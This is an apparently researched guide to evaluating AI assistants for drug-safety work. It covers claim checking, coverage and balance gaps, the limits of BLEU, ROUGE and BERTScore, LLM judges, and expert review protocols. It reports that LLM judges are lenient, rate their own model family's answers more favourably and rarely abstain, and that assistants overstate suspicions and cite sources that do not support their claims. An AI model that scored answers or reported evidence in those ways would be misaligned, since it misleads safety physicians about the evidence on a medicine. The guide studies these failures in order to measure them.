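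Results from the biomedical track show why checking source support alone is not enough. Sahoo and colleagues report that, across 50 entries, an average of 83% of citations supported their claims, but the answers contained only 36% of the required points. Assessors still found 96% of answers acceptable in the 17 entries they read. The 250-word limit partly explains the low coverage, but the high acceptance rate suggests that people who read an answer on its own don't notice what it lacks.

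### A worked example with 20 claims

Suppose a safety physician asks whether medicine Y caused liver injury in five patients. The evidence file has ten required points, six for a causal link and four against it. The assistant's answer covers seven of them:

| Points for a causal link | In the answer | Points against | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five fell ill within a month of starting | Yes | Two had viral hepatitis | Yes |
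| Four improved after stopping | Yes | One was taking another medicine that harms the liver | No |
| One relapsed on restarting | Yes | A trial in 2,000 patients found no more injury than on placebo | No |
| Higher doses preceded worse injury | Yes | A large cohort study found no higher risk | No |
| Rats given the medicine developed liver damage | Yes | | |
| A chemically similar medicine injures the liver | Yes | | |

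The checker finds that the cited passages back 16 of the answer's 20 claims. Two claims about the medicine's approval give the wrong reference, but another document backs them. No document backs the claim that the injury is more common in women. The last claim, that all five patients survived, is false because one died.

Source support is 16/20 (80%), and 18 of the 20 claims are true as far as the collection shows. Coverage is 7/10 (70%), but the answer covers 6/6 points for a causal link (100%) and only 1/4 against it (25%), so the balance gap is 75 percentage points. The answer omits the trial and the cohort study, so a physician who trusted it would think the evidence for a causal link with medicine Y is much stronger than it is.

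Correcting the faulty claims wouldn't solve this. Deleting all four would raise source support to 100% but leave coverage and the balance gap unchanged. The evaluator has to check the retrieval log to see whether the search failed to pass the trial and the cohort study to the model, or the model received them and left them out.

The false claim about survival is a critical error, meaning one that could change a safety decision if nobody caught it, but it lowers source support by the same 5 points as a wrong reference for the approval date. The evaluator should therefore list critical errors individually beside the percentages.

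With only four points against, covering one more or one fewer changes that side's coverage by 25 percentage points. The gap in a single answer is therefore a reason to read that answer, but judging the assistant requires the gaps from many questions. Their average shows whether the assistant tends to blame medicines or defend them. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, the evaluator should also report how many answers had a large gap in either direction.

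### Why text-overlap scores are a poor substitute

This checking takes time, so developers often use software that compares an answer with a reference text written by an expert. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases the two texts share. BLEU is based on the share of the output that also appears in the reference, while ROUGE was designed to measure how much of the reference appears in the output. BERTScore compares vectors for the words instead, so it can give credit for a paraphrase.

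If the reference is "The medicine was not associated with liver injury", an answer that drops "not" still gets an F1 of 0.93 on single-word overlap. "Patients taking it had no more hepatotoxicity than others" scores 0, although its meaning is close to that of the reference.

For a 2024 poster, a team from FDA and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had small language models summarise pharmacovigilance case reports and compared the results with 26 summaries by human reviewers. One report described a 60-year-old man who had an allergic reaction after an injection of tirzepatide and went to the emergency room. The model's summary scored 0.94 on BERTScore and 0.54 on ROUGE, which the team considered relatively good. But the summary described him as admitted to hospital, a more severe outcome, and placed the reaction after his first dose, a detail the report did not mention.

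Those models are long out of date, but the weakness is in the scores, which would treat the same two errors the same way today. The FDA team also tried using the model's word probabilities to detect invented content, but found no meaningful pattern. Comparing the names, events and doses in the summary with those in the report was more informative, although the extraction software missed some key events.

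Overlap scores can also conflict with one another and with what readers want. In *Creation of Scientific Response Documents for Addressing Product Medical Information Inquiries*, Lau, Bisht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase trial results for drug companies' replies to doctors. They wanted a low BLEU score, to avoid copying, and a high score for similarity of meaning. Of three reviewers, one preferred paraphrases that scored high on both, one preferred high similarity whatever the BLEU score, and one had no clear preference.

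One of their examples is more worrying than the disagreement, because a paraphrase that omitted a serious reaction still scored 0.76 for similarity. The original text described a woman on sitagliptin who had a serious drop in blood platelets, which the investigator attributed to the medicine. The summary left her out, and so did the paraphrase made from it. A second example kept a case of the same reaction and scored 0.86, but a reader could not tell from those two scores that the first paraphrase had lost a serious reaction. The first paraphrase also had the lower BLEU score, which the team regarded as a sign of better paraphrasing.

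Exact matching can also reject good output. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, Versteeg, De Bruin and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 kinds of information from 50 reports on whether England's health service should pay for a medicine. When rule-based software looked for the condition each medicine treats, none of its output matched the reference word for word, but 94% contained the right information. A language model did better overall, with 88% to 98% accuracy on 12 of the 14 items when people judged the meaning. It was only about 70% accurate on the other two, the comparison treatment and whether the medicine worked better than that treatment, which often require interpretation.

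A developer can still use overlap scores to detect that a software update has changed the output, but not to determine whether the change made the answers safer.

### Language models as judges

A more promising shortcut is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. It can read the claim and the passage together, so it can take the word "not" into account.

The main argument for using an LLM judge is scale. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the statements for VeriFact, or about 7 minutes per statement. At that rate, a test with 200 questions and 20 claims per answer would take them nearly 500 hours. Genovese and colleagues cite a study in which an LLM judge scored a clinical summary in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the physicians' scores, where 1 means perfect agreement.

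Judges also catch errors that people miss. In another study in the same review, a judge flagged that an answer about asthma included medicines for other conditions, which the human reviewers had overlooked. Thakur and colleagues had a new assessor re-examine 537 cases in which GPT-4o and a human had disagreed on whether a passage supported a sentence. The new assessor agreed with GPT-4o in about half of the cases and with the original human in about a third. Because the sample included only disagreements, it doesn't measure the overall accuracy of GPT-4o or the human, but it shows that a human label can't be assumed correct.

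#### Agreement with experts

Agreement between automated and human judgements varies with the task. VeriFact matched the clinicians' agreed labels on 93% of sentences and 89% of single claims. In the TREC study, GPT-4o and the human assessors chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of 6,742 sentences. Given how often each used the three labels, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. They disagreed most about partial support, which is another reason to split sentences into claims.

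In two recent studies of medical exam questions with open answers, LLM judges had similar kappas with medical experts, but only in the first was this close to the experts' agreement with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges on 3,800 questions with five answers each. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, and individual physicians averaged 0.71 with the consensus of their colleagues. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found a kappa of 0.65 between its judge and medical experts, while the experts reached 0.92 with each other.

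The judges performed about equally well, but one group of experts agreed with each other much more closely than the other group did. The 0.92 agreement between experts comes from a small set of control questions, after the researchers had removed one expert as an outlier, so it probably overstates how well experts agree. To interpret a judge's kappa, an evaluator needs to know the experts' own kappa on the same material.

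#### Leniency, self-preference and silence about doubt

LLM judges tend to be lenient. In the Polish study, the judge accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the experts accepted 220. Lasik and colleagues found that the judge relied on similarity to the reference answer and often missed errors in additional content. This is a serious weakness when evaluating a safety assistant, because its long answers can easily include a false sentence after a correct one. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the TREC assessors, labelling 18% of the sentences unsupported compared with their 35%.

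A judge's accuracy also differs between criteria. Genovese and colleagues tested five open-weight judges, now old, on 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The judges matched clinicians on 98% of answers when judging agreement with scientific consensus, but on only 68% when judging missing content and 70% when judging the extent of possible harm. The high figures are less impressive because nearly all the answers fell into the same category on the easier criteria. The low figures are for omissions and harm, which matter most in a safety evaluation.

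An LLM judge may favour answers from related models. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. Using several judges reduces this problem, but they are still not independent. Thakur and colleagues gave their disputed cases to a Llama model. On the cases that people had labelled without seeing GPT-4o's answer, the Llama model had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the human assessors. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who worked separately.

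Model judges also rarely abstain. Philipp and colleagues allowed both physicians and models to do so. The physicians abstained more often as questions became harder, but seven of the nine models abstained in about 0.5% of evaluations or fewer, and two of the strongest never did. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available, so current models might do better at higher settings. An evaluator can test whether a judge abstains when it should by including claims that the supplied passages can't settle.

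#### Matching answers to required points

A judge asked whether an answer is missing anything has to work out what the answer should contain. Giving it the experts' list of required points leaves the easier task of finding each point in the answer. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found closer agreement with human evaluation when models only did this matching than when they also wrote the points. The rule against model-drafted evidence files also applies to the required points, because a competent assistant can reproduce points that a model wrote, as *Insider Knowledge* (2026) warns.

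Automatic matching ranks systems much as people do, but its scores can differ from theirs. In the TREC 2025 results, one entry covered 37% of the vital points when people matched them and 50% when a model did. A company that requires 45% would reject that system on the human scores and accept it on the model's. The direction of the difference isn't predictable, since a year earlier *The Great Nugget Recall* found model assessors stricter than human ones. The evaluator should therefore set any threshold using the same method that will produce the scores.

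#### Conditions for relying on a judge

The judge should come from a different model family than the assistant. Experts also need to validate it on each criterion separately, because a judge that catches factual errors may still miss omissions. For example, in *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate reports on 110 clinical cases, used those ratings to calibrate the judge on each criterion, and then applied it to 190 other cases. An evaluator of a safety assistant should keep some expert-labelled answers out of the calibration and check whether the judge agrees with the experts on those.

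The experts must label the answers before they see the judge's labels. When TREC assessors could see GPT-4o's label, their exact agreement with it was 72%, compared with 56% when they couldn't. The two conditions used different questions, but some assessors probably deferred to the model, and agreement that comes from deference can't validate the model's labels.

A validated judge can then direct the experts' time. Suppose it reads 4,000 claims and marks 3,600 as supported. Experts check all 400 of the others and find that 100 are supported after all. They also check a random 200 of the 3,600 and find that 12, or 6%, are not supported, which suggests about 216 such claims among the 3,600. The corrected estimate of source support is

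(3,600 − 216 + 100) / 4,000 = 87%

with a 95% range of roughly 83% to 89%. The experts have checked 600 claims instead of 4,000. Claims about deaths, pregnancy or a new warning should go to them whatever the judge decides, because a random sample of 200 could easily contain none of the few that matter most.

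## Running the expert review

Experts have to judge whether an answer weighs the evidence defensibly, whether any alternative cause it omits is important, and whether it states the uncertainty fairly. For example, a checker can confirm that two patients recovered after stopping medicine X, but an expert has to judge whether the answer gives those recoveries too much weight.

*Confident but unsupported*, a study of language models and drug-induced liver injury, points out that a response can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. For example, an answer might accurately describe a study in which medicine X damaged rats' livers, then use it as the main argument for a warning. Every claim would pass the source check, but a toxicologist would ask whether the rats had received fifty times the human dose.

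Reviewers also need medical knowledge to judge how much a missing cause matters. When an answer discusses a patient's liver failure, it may not matter if it omits an occasional paracetamol tablet, but if the patient took an overdose, the answer has left out the most likely explanation. Reviewers need the same knowledge to judge whether an answer expresses the right degree of uncertainty. "A link is possible" is too weak for a patient who relapsed each time she restarted the medicine, and may be too strong for one who fell ill a year after stopping it.

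An LLM judge is a poor substitute for expert reviewers. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

### Choosing the reviewers

The panel needs a safety physician, who can judge whether the timing and symptoms fit the medicine and what else could explain them. An epidemiologist can judge the studies, for instance whether a cohort study of liver injury accounted for alcohol use. A product specialist knows details that the others would miss, such as a 2019 formulation change that doubled the amount absorbed.

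At least one reviewer should come from outside the product team and, if the question is contested, from outside the company, as with the evidence files. No one should review a question whose evidence file they compiled, because they would tend to look for their own points.

Reviewers may need more than general knowledge of the field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes three ways of assigning long research answers to expert reviewers. Experts received questions at random, sorted questions into those within, near and outside their expertise, or judged answers to questions they had written themselves. The reason for the third method is that the person who asks a question knows best what the answer has to contain. A safety department can copy it by asking the physician who raised a past question to review the assistant's answer. That physician may remember the outcome, so the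 other reviewers of that answer should be people who do not know it.

A short pilot tests both the reviewers and their instructions. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to patients' questions. They ran two pilots first, and asked physicians who disagreed strongly with the others to explain why. A reviewer who can't explain a rating in a pilot is unlikely to write useful comments later.

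Each answer needs at least three reviewers. If 60 questions each have one answer from the assistant and one from a person, and three reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every answer, the ratings alone take 120 hours. An evaluator with less time should reserve the full panel for multifactorial and contested questions and use only the claim check for look-up questions.

### The review protocol

Each expert first answers the question from the documents, without the assistant. The answer can be a few sentences giving a conclusion, the main reasons and how sure the expert is. In *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis*, three physicians read all of a patient's original imaging reports before they looked at any model's summary. Having experts also write an answer records what they thought before they read a fluent alternative, but it may make them attached to their own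 conclusions. The evaluator can check for this by comparing how each expert rates answers that share their conclusion with how they rate answers that don't.

Next, the evaluator mixes the assistant's answers with answers written by people who are not on the panel. These writers use the same frozen documents, length limit and reference style as the assistant. In the imaging study, reviewers saw the letters A, B and C instead of the models' names, and the evaluator can use the same kind of label to hide whether a person or the assistant wrote an answer.

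Answers written by professionals often fail the same test. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at GSK that used a language model to translate Japanese case reports into English. Two bilingual drug-safety experts first checked a contractor's existing translations of 210 reports and judged that only 125 (60%) captured the original meaning well enough. An evaluator who had treated the contractor's translations as correct would have blamed the model for some of the contractor's mistakes.

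Blinding can fail even when names are removed, because reviewers could learn to recognise the assistant's answers by their length. In Bologna and colleagues' study, the physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for a Llama model. At the end of the review, the evaluator should ask reviewers to guess who wrote each answer. If half the answers came from the assistant and reviewers guess right 80% of the time, the blinding didn't work, and the evaluator should say so when reporting the results.

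Each expert then rates the answers alone, in a random order that differs between experts. The expert must give a written reason for every rating, citing a document, and mark any critical error separately. Experts should also rate some answers twice, weeks apart, without being told. Bologna and colleagues repeated six answers for each physician, which was too few to draw conclusions, so 20 or more would be better.

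The experts meet only after the evaluator has locked these ratings. Each gives an opinion in turn before the open discussion starts, so the most senior person doesn't set the direction. After the discussion, they can change their ratings in private, and the evaluator keeps both versions. A reviewer who changes a rating because a colleague pointed out an overlooked blood test has corrected a mistake, but three reviewers who change theirs without giving a reason may have just deferred to someone.

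*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) provides a 24-item checklist for reporting the finished review, designed for studies in which language models summarise medical texts. Each review should have at least two independent experts, and researchers should justify the number they used. They should also describe the blinding, the randomised worklist, the agreement statistics and how they resolved disagreements.

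Such reporting is rare. Of the 216 publications that Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed, 211 did not refer to any reporting standard. Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 studies with expert ratings and found that only four reported how well the experts agreed. The checklist also has weaknesses. Its 11 panellists all worked in one country, none is listed as a drug-safety specialist, and nobody had tried it on real papers before publication. It is a useful guide to what to disclose, but a study can disclose everything on it and still be badly designed.

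### Rating scales, preferences and tasks

CIOMS notes that generated text usually has no single correct version and regards human evaluation as the gold standard. The methods it mentions include asking experts which of two outputs they prefer and measuring how well people perform a task using the output. Many medical studies use a rating scale instead.

A scale is most useful when each level describes a consequence. Hakim and colleagues did this for the model's translations, which two drug-safety experts rated independently, with a senior expert resolving their differences. The scale transfers easily to an assistant's answers:

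| Score | Meaning in Hakim and colleagues' study | Invented example for medicine X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Essentially no error | Everything matches the documents |
| 4 | Minor errors that don't affect interpretation | The wrong month for the publication of trial 14 |
| 3 | Errors that might have a small effect on interpretation | "Several patients recovered", when two did |
| 2 | An error that would change the interpretation | No mention that one patient had hepatitis B |
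| 1 | An unacceptable error | The liver cases belong to a different medicine |

In the results table, 32 of the 210 translations (15%) scored 2 for correctness and none scored 1, although the figure in the paper's text is 12.6%. On a separate yes-or-no checklist, reviewers found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 127 translations (60%). The results differ so much partly because the checklist counted any error, including a misspelt name, while the correctness scale measured the effect of errors. The model was small and is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

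The wording of the score levels needs checking before anyone uses them. In the published key, the completeness question describes completeness only for a score of 5. The descriptions for 4 to 1 are the same as those for the clarity question and describe readability, such as "difficult to understand". A reviewer who followed the key literally would have given a high score to a clear translation that left out half the report.

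Averaging these scores hides the errors that matter. Nine 5s and one 1 average 4.6, the same as six 5s and four 4s. The evaluator should also report how many answers scored 1 or 2, and list them.

Reviewers also need to know whether they are rating the whole answer or a part of it. Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate 300 answers both ways:

| What physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
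|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentences. The figures use a version of kappa that assumes raters who guess would choose every category equally often. This version gives higher values than the usual kappa when most ratings fall in the same category, so the figures are not comparable with kappas from other studies.

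The pattern is still helpful for planning a safety review. A sentence is either correct or not, but its relevance depends on the text around it. Experts should judge weighing, missing causes and uncertainty on the whole answer, and leave correctness to the claim-by-claim check. The low agreement on risks is a warning against vague questions. "Does the answer communicate the risks?" leaves each physician to decide which risks count, while "Would a reader learn that untreated fever can harm the fetus?" is much easier to answer.

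Reviewers also agree less when they are asked for broad impressions. In the German study of exam questions, Philipp and colleagues found a mean kappa of 0.61 between pairs of physicians judging whether an answer was correct, but agreement of only 0.21 on a similar measure when the same physicians rated how difficult the questions were.

Pairwise preference avoids defining levels, because the expert only chooses the better of two answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that this often produces higher agreement than scoring, as the task is simpler. It suits a choice between two versions of an assistant. But the better answer may still be dangerous, and a reviewer may prefer an answer because it reads more smoothly. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of systems. On 200 questions, comparing three systems takes 600 pairs and comparing six takes 3,000.

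Experts must compare the two versions on a fair number of questions before their preference is reliable. If they prefer the new version on 60 of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true preference rate is about 50% to 69%, so the two versions could be nearly equal.

Task success is the measure closest to the assistant's purpose. The evaluator might ask 12 safety assessors to write short signal assessments, half of them with the assistant and half without, while a blinded panel rates the finished documents. CIOMS warns that experience with such tests in pharmacovigilance is limited, and that they have to allow for differences in people's skills and preferences. Each assessor should therefore answer some questions with the assistant and different ones without it. The assessors should also have the same qualifications as the staff who will use the assistant, because professors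 may correct a bad draft that a new employee would accept.

For most evaluations, the best main method is to have experts rate answers on a scale and give written reasons, since this shows how bad the worst answers are. Expert preferences can then help choose between versions of the assistant, and a small task-based test can show whether better answers lead to better work.

### Analysing the written comments

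Reviewers' written comments can help explain why their scores differ. In *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026), two clinicians rated ten answers about patients' records. For relevance and conciseness, the first gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the second 3.3. Their comments show that both found the answers too wordy, but the first liked the extra details about follow-up after discharge. The developers could respond by cutting copied text and keeping the follow-up plans, changes they could not have identified from the averages alone.

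Comments are also easy to misuse, because a reader can find a quotation to support almost any view. In a rigorous analysis, two people first read the same batch of perhaps 40 comments and separately note the type of error each comment describes. They then merge their notes into a running list that gives each type a definition, an example and a near miss, meaning an error that could be mistaken for that type. For instance, "overstates strength" covers "caused" where the source says "may have caused", but not a wrong number of patients.

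The two people then code the remaining comments separately, without knowing which answers came from the assistant. A comment can have several codes. When they find a new type of error, they add it to the list and check the earlier comments for it.

Agreement between the coders shows whether they can apply the definitions consistently. In their review of 83 pharmacovigilance studies, Kim and colleagues had two reviewers judge each study's risk of bias in seven areas. The reviewers agreed on 525 of 581 judgements before discussion, a kappa of 0.84. Kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 between areas, so an evaluator should calculate it for each error type as well as overall. Free comments will probably produce lower values because they are less structured than a risk-of-bias form.

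Counting the answers affected by a problem and the reviewers who noticed it shows how common it is better than counting comments does, because one reviewer may complain about the same problem 30 times.

Before accepting a conclusion, the coders look for answers that contradict it. An invented record shows how this can change the result:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| First conclusion | The assistant leaves out other possible causes of an event |
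| Basis | 14 comments by four of the panel's five members, on 11 of the 20 answers whose evidence files list other causes |
| Counterexamples | The other nine answers named every cause. Eight of them were about a single patient. |
| Revised conclusion | The assistant leaves out causes mainly when a question covers several patients: 10 of 11 such answers, compared with 1 of 9 about one patient |
| Signed | Both coders, with dates and links to the comments |

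The first conclusion would have led the developers to add a general instruction about other causes. The revised one suggests that the assistant loses track of individual patients when it merges their reports, which needs a different fix.

CIOMS recommends reading individual errors for a similar reason, and gives the example of software that removes names from case reports. Users may lose trust in the software if it misses a full name after "Mr", however good its overall score, whereas even an expert might hesitate over "AF", which could be someone's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation. CIOMS also advises looking at correct outputs to see whether the system solved hard cases or only trivial ones.

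The record has to preserve earlier judgements when people revise them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to false accusations of error, requires experts to relabel the affected sample before the final report whenever the researchers revise a scoring rule. The researchers also keep the original labels so that others can examine the disagreements. A safety department can likewise keep dated copies of the ratings, the comments and each version of the code list.

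### Why experts disagree

The largest analysis of this question is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models respond to health questions. For each case, physicians read a conversation and a model's response and decided whether the response met a particular criterion. The analysis covers 29,511 cases judged by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of them.

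Borgohain and Mariathas first examined what explained the variance in the verdicts. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4%, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 81.8% overstates the noise in expert judgement. The statistical model has no separate term for the response, so the figure also includes ordinary differences in quality between responses. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of their share. If two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The unexplained variance is 0.148, so about a quarter of it probably reflects real differences in quality.

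The small share for individual physicians is more useful to an evaluator, because it suggests that replacing strict or lenient reviewers won't reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated, so this is weak evidence against matching reviewers to questions.

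Other physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed a comparison over 8,526 cases:

| Kind of question | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question lacked information, but hardly more often when there was no clear medical answer. They were judging the responses, and two physicians can hold different views on a treatment and still agree that a response describes the uncertainty well. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups, at 19%, while those about asking for more context had the highest, at 30%.

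The lesson for a safety review is to clarify the questions before the experts start. Reviewers asked "Is medicine X safe for the liver?" have to guess the dose, the patients and the decision at stake. They will disagree less if asked "Do the cases received by 30 June 2026 justify a new warning for adults on the approved dose?" Clearer questions will remove only some of the disagreement, since the kind of uncertainty explained just 3.4% of the variation. Also, 94% of the cases had only two raters, so most disagreements were ties, and nobody could tell which physician held the unusual view.

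No physician rated the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate lasting differences of opinion from passing ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. This is the reason for showing reviewers some answers twice.

A much smaller study, *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), shows reasons for disagreement in detail. It used invented lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. Two oncologists separately labelled 50 of them without seeing the intended labels or any AI output. They could label the treatment supported, partly supported or unsupported, or say that the case lacked the information needed to decide. They chose the same label for 34 of the 50 cases (kappa 0.553).

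Fifteen of the 16 disagreements were about whether the information was sufficient or whether the treatment was the best available. The oncologists differed on only one of the 20 cases with a plainly unsupported treatment, but on nine of the ten with important information missing. One oncologist followed the written definitions and asked for the patient's general condition and earlier treatments, while the other was usually willing to decide from the genetic findings.

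Ashrafi and colleagues did not make the two experts agree, and reported their disagreement as a finding. This was a good decision, because a forced consensus would have hidden that some oncologists would act on less information than others. Some of the disagreement may still come from the instructions, since one expert seems to have applied the study's definitions and the other normal practice. The researchers had also picked 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems disagreed about them, so the experts would probably agree more often on ordinary cases.

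### When to settle a disagreement and when to report it

The evaluator should settle a disagreement between reviewers if it can be resolved with a document, a date or a calculation. Suppose an answer says that a patient's liver tests improved after she stopped medicine X. Two reviewers accept this, and the third marks it as a critical error. The case report shows that her enzyme levels peaked on 6 March and had halved by 11 March, but she didn't stop the medicine until 12 March. She was already recovering, so stopping the medicine can't explain the start of the improvement. All three reviewers now agree, and the evaluator records a critical error.

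The original two-to-one split stays in the file because it shows that two qualified people missed the error, and the company may be relying on people like them to catch such errors in daily use.

Other disagreements remain after everyone has read the same pages. Suppose another answer calls the evidence against medicine X "weak". Two reviewers find this fair, because only four patients had liver injury outside the trial, and the two severe cases in trial 14 could easily be due to chance. If the medicine had no effect, both cases would still fall in the treated group about one time in four. The third reviewer thinks "weak" is misleading, because two of the four patients recovered after stopping the medicine and had no other known cause. The reviewers can't settle this by checking a document. The evaluator therefore reports that two of three reviewers found the wording fair, and gives each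 side's reasons.

A vote could settle the label, but it would not resolve this disagreement. In Philipp and colleagues' study, a rating from one more physician settled 2,537 of the 2,770 answers that earlier ratings had left open, which is an efficient way to label exam answers. For the word "weak", a fourth reviewer would produce either a three-to-one majority or a tie, and the safety physician reading that result would learn less from it than from the two reasons the reviewers gave.

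Reviewers sometimes disagree because the instructions are unclear. If one reviewer counts a missing dose as a critical error and another doesn't, they may agree about the answer but define "critical error" differently. The evaluator then has to clarify the definition and ask the reviewers to re-rate every answer it affects, including those they happened to agree on.

A senior panel can help with cases that should have an answer but remain unresolved. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) sent its two most senior panels the 20 hospital cases on which the first experts and the AI models had differed most. The researchers allowed that either side might be wrong, and the senior panels saw both sets of diagnoses. In a safety review, the senior panel should see both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the assistant, because its members might otherwise side with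 their colleagues.

### The objection that expert review is only opinion

A different panel would give somewhat different scores, and agreement between reviewers, as measured by kappa, doesn't prove that their judgements are correct. A developer whose assistant has done badly therefore has some grounds to object that the review is just a collection of opinions, and that other experts would have liked the answers better.

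But the protocol produces opinions that other people can check. If a reviewer writes "overstates the evidence, because the rats received fifty times the human dose", the developer can check the dose in the document and rebut the criticism if the figure is wrong. Otherwise the criticism stands, whoever made it. A score of 2 without a reason can't be checked this way, so the evaluator should give it little weight.

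The evaluator can also measure how much the opinions depend on which expert gives them. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians agreed on 67% of scores in one set of diagnostic cases and on 95% in a set about managing patients. Both sets of scores are opinions, but a second physician's score was much more likely to match the first in the patient-management set. A developer has a strong reason to fix the critical errors a safety panel identifies if the panel agrees on 95% of them, but at 67% agreement has reason to read the reviewers' comments first.

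Leaving expert judgement out of the evaluation wouldn't remove it from the decisions the assistant supports. When EMA's safety committee decides whether a few liver cases justify a warning, its members weigh incomplete evidence much as expert reviewers do. An assistant that helps prepare such decisions has to satisfy the people who make them.

The objection is harder to answer when all the experts share a mistake. People with the same training may overlook the same alternative cause, which makes their high agreement falsely reassuring. Outside reviewers reduce this risk but can't remove it. The evaluator can also keep the experts' first answers and reasons, and compare them with later evidence. If the panel found it fair to call the case against medicine X "weak" in 2026, and a large trial finds clear liver damage in 2028, the evaluator can check those reasons to see whether the experts misread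 the evidence they had or whether the evidence they needed didn't exist yet.

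## When a plausible answer is taken for verified evidence

In daily use, one safety physician rather than a panel reads the assistant's answer, perhaps ten minutes before a meeting, and decides whether to copy it into a signal assessment. Colleagues who read that assessment are likely to treat the copied text as verified evidence, meaning a statement that a named person has traced to its source and found to match that source in content and strength. If nobody has done this, the text is only plausible, even if it cites many references.

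### How it happens

In the crudest error, the assistant invents a study. It might cite a cohort study of 12,000 patients that found no liver injury with medicine X. Retrieval reduces this risk, but real documents can also contain invented references. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers, found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. The fakes were correctly formatted and had real researchers' names and plausible dates, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. If a company's files include one of these papers, its assistant can repeat the invented study while citing a real document.

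A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Suppose an answer says that liver enzymes return to normal two weeks after patients stop medicine X, and cites a trial that took its last blood sample on the final day of treatment. A physician who opens the report sees that it covers medicine X and the liver, and may not check when the last sample was taken.

The assistant can turn a suspicion into a finding by changing a few words. For example, a hospital doctor reports "liver failure, possibly related to medicine X", and the assistant writes that medicine X caused liver failure.

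If five documents describe the same patient's liver failure, the assistant may count five patients. A reader who opens all five references will find liver failure in each one and may take the count as verified.

A summary can leave out disagreement among assessors. For example, two assessors may think medicine X contributed to a death while a third attributes the death to hepatitis. If the assistant writes that "assessors concluded that medicine X contributed", a physician who reads only the summary won't learn that hepatitis was another possible explanation.

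Readers can mistake a failed search for evidence that a medicine is safe. Suppose older reports of kidney failure refer to medicine X only by its laboratory code, so the assistant's search misses them. The assistant correctly says that it found no cases, and a physician then writes in the signal assessment that the medicine does not harm the kidneys.

Finally, the assistant's own text can become one of its sources. For example, a physician might save one of its summaries in the collection, and the assistant might cite that summary when a colleague later asks the same question. Any error in the summary would then appear to be supported by a dated company document with a physician's name on it.

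A reviewer who opens the cited passage will usually catch an invented study, an unsupported claim or an overstated suspicion. The same check can miss double-counted patients, undisclosed disputes, failed searches and recycled summaries, because the information needed to detect them is outside that passage.

### How often models make these errors

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup, which uses a language model to compare medical statements with the sources cited for them. They tested seven models on 800 questions, producing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search was the model most like an assistant with retrieval. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, and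 nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results.

Those models are now old, but a later test had similar results. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on 130 general research questions. Nearly all the links from the leading models worked, and most led to a page on the right subject. The facts matched the page much less often, and newer versions were not reliably better:

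| Model | Citations on the right subject | Citations that supported the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 59% |
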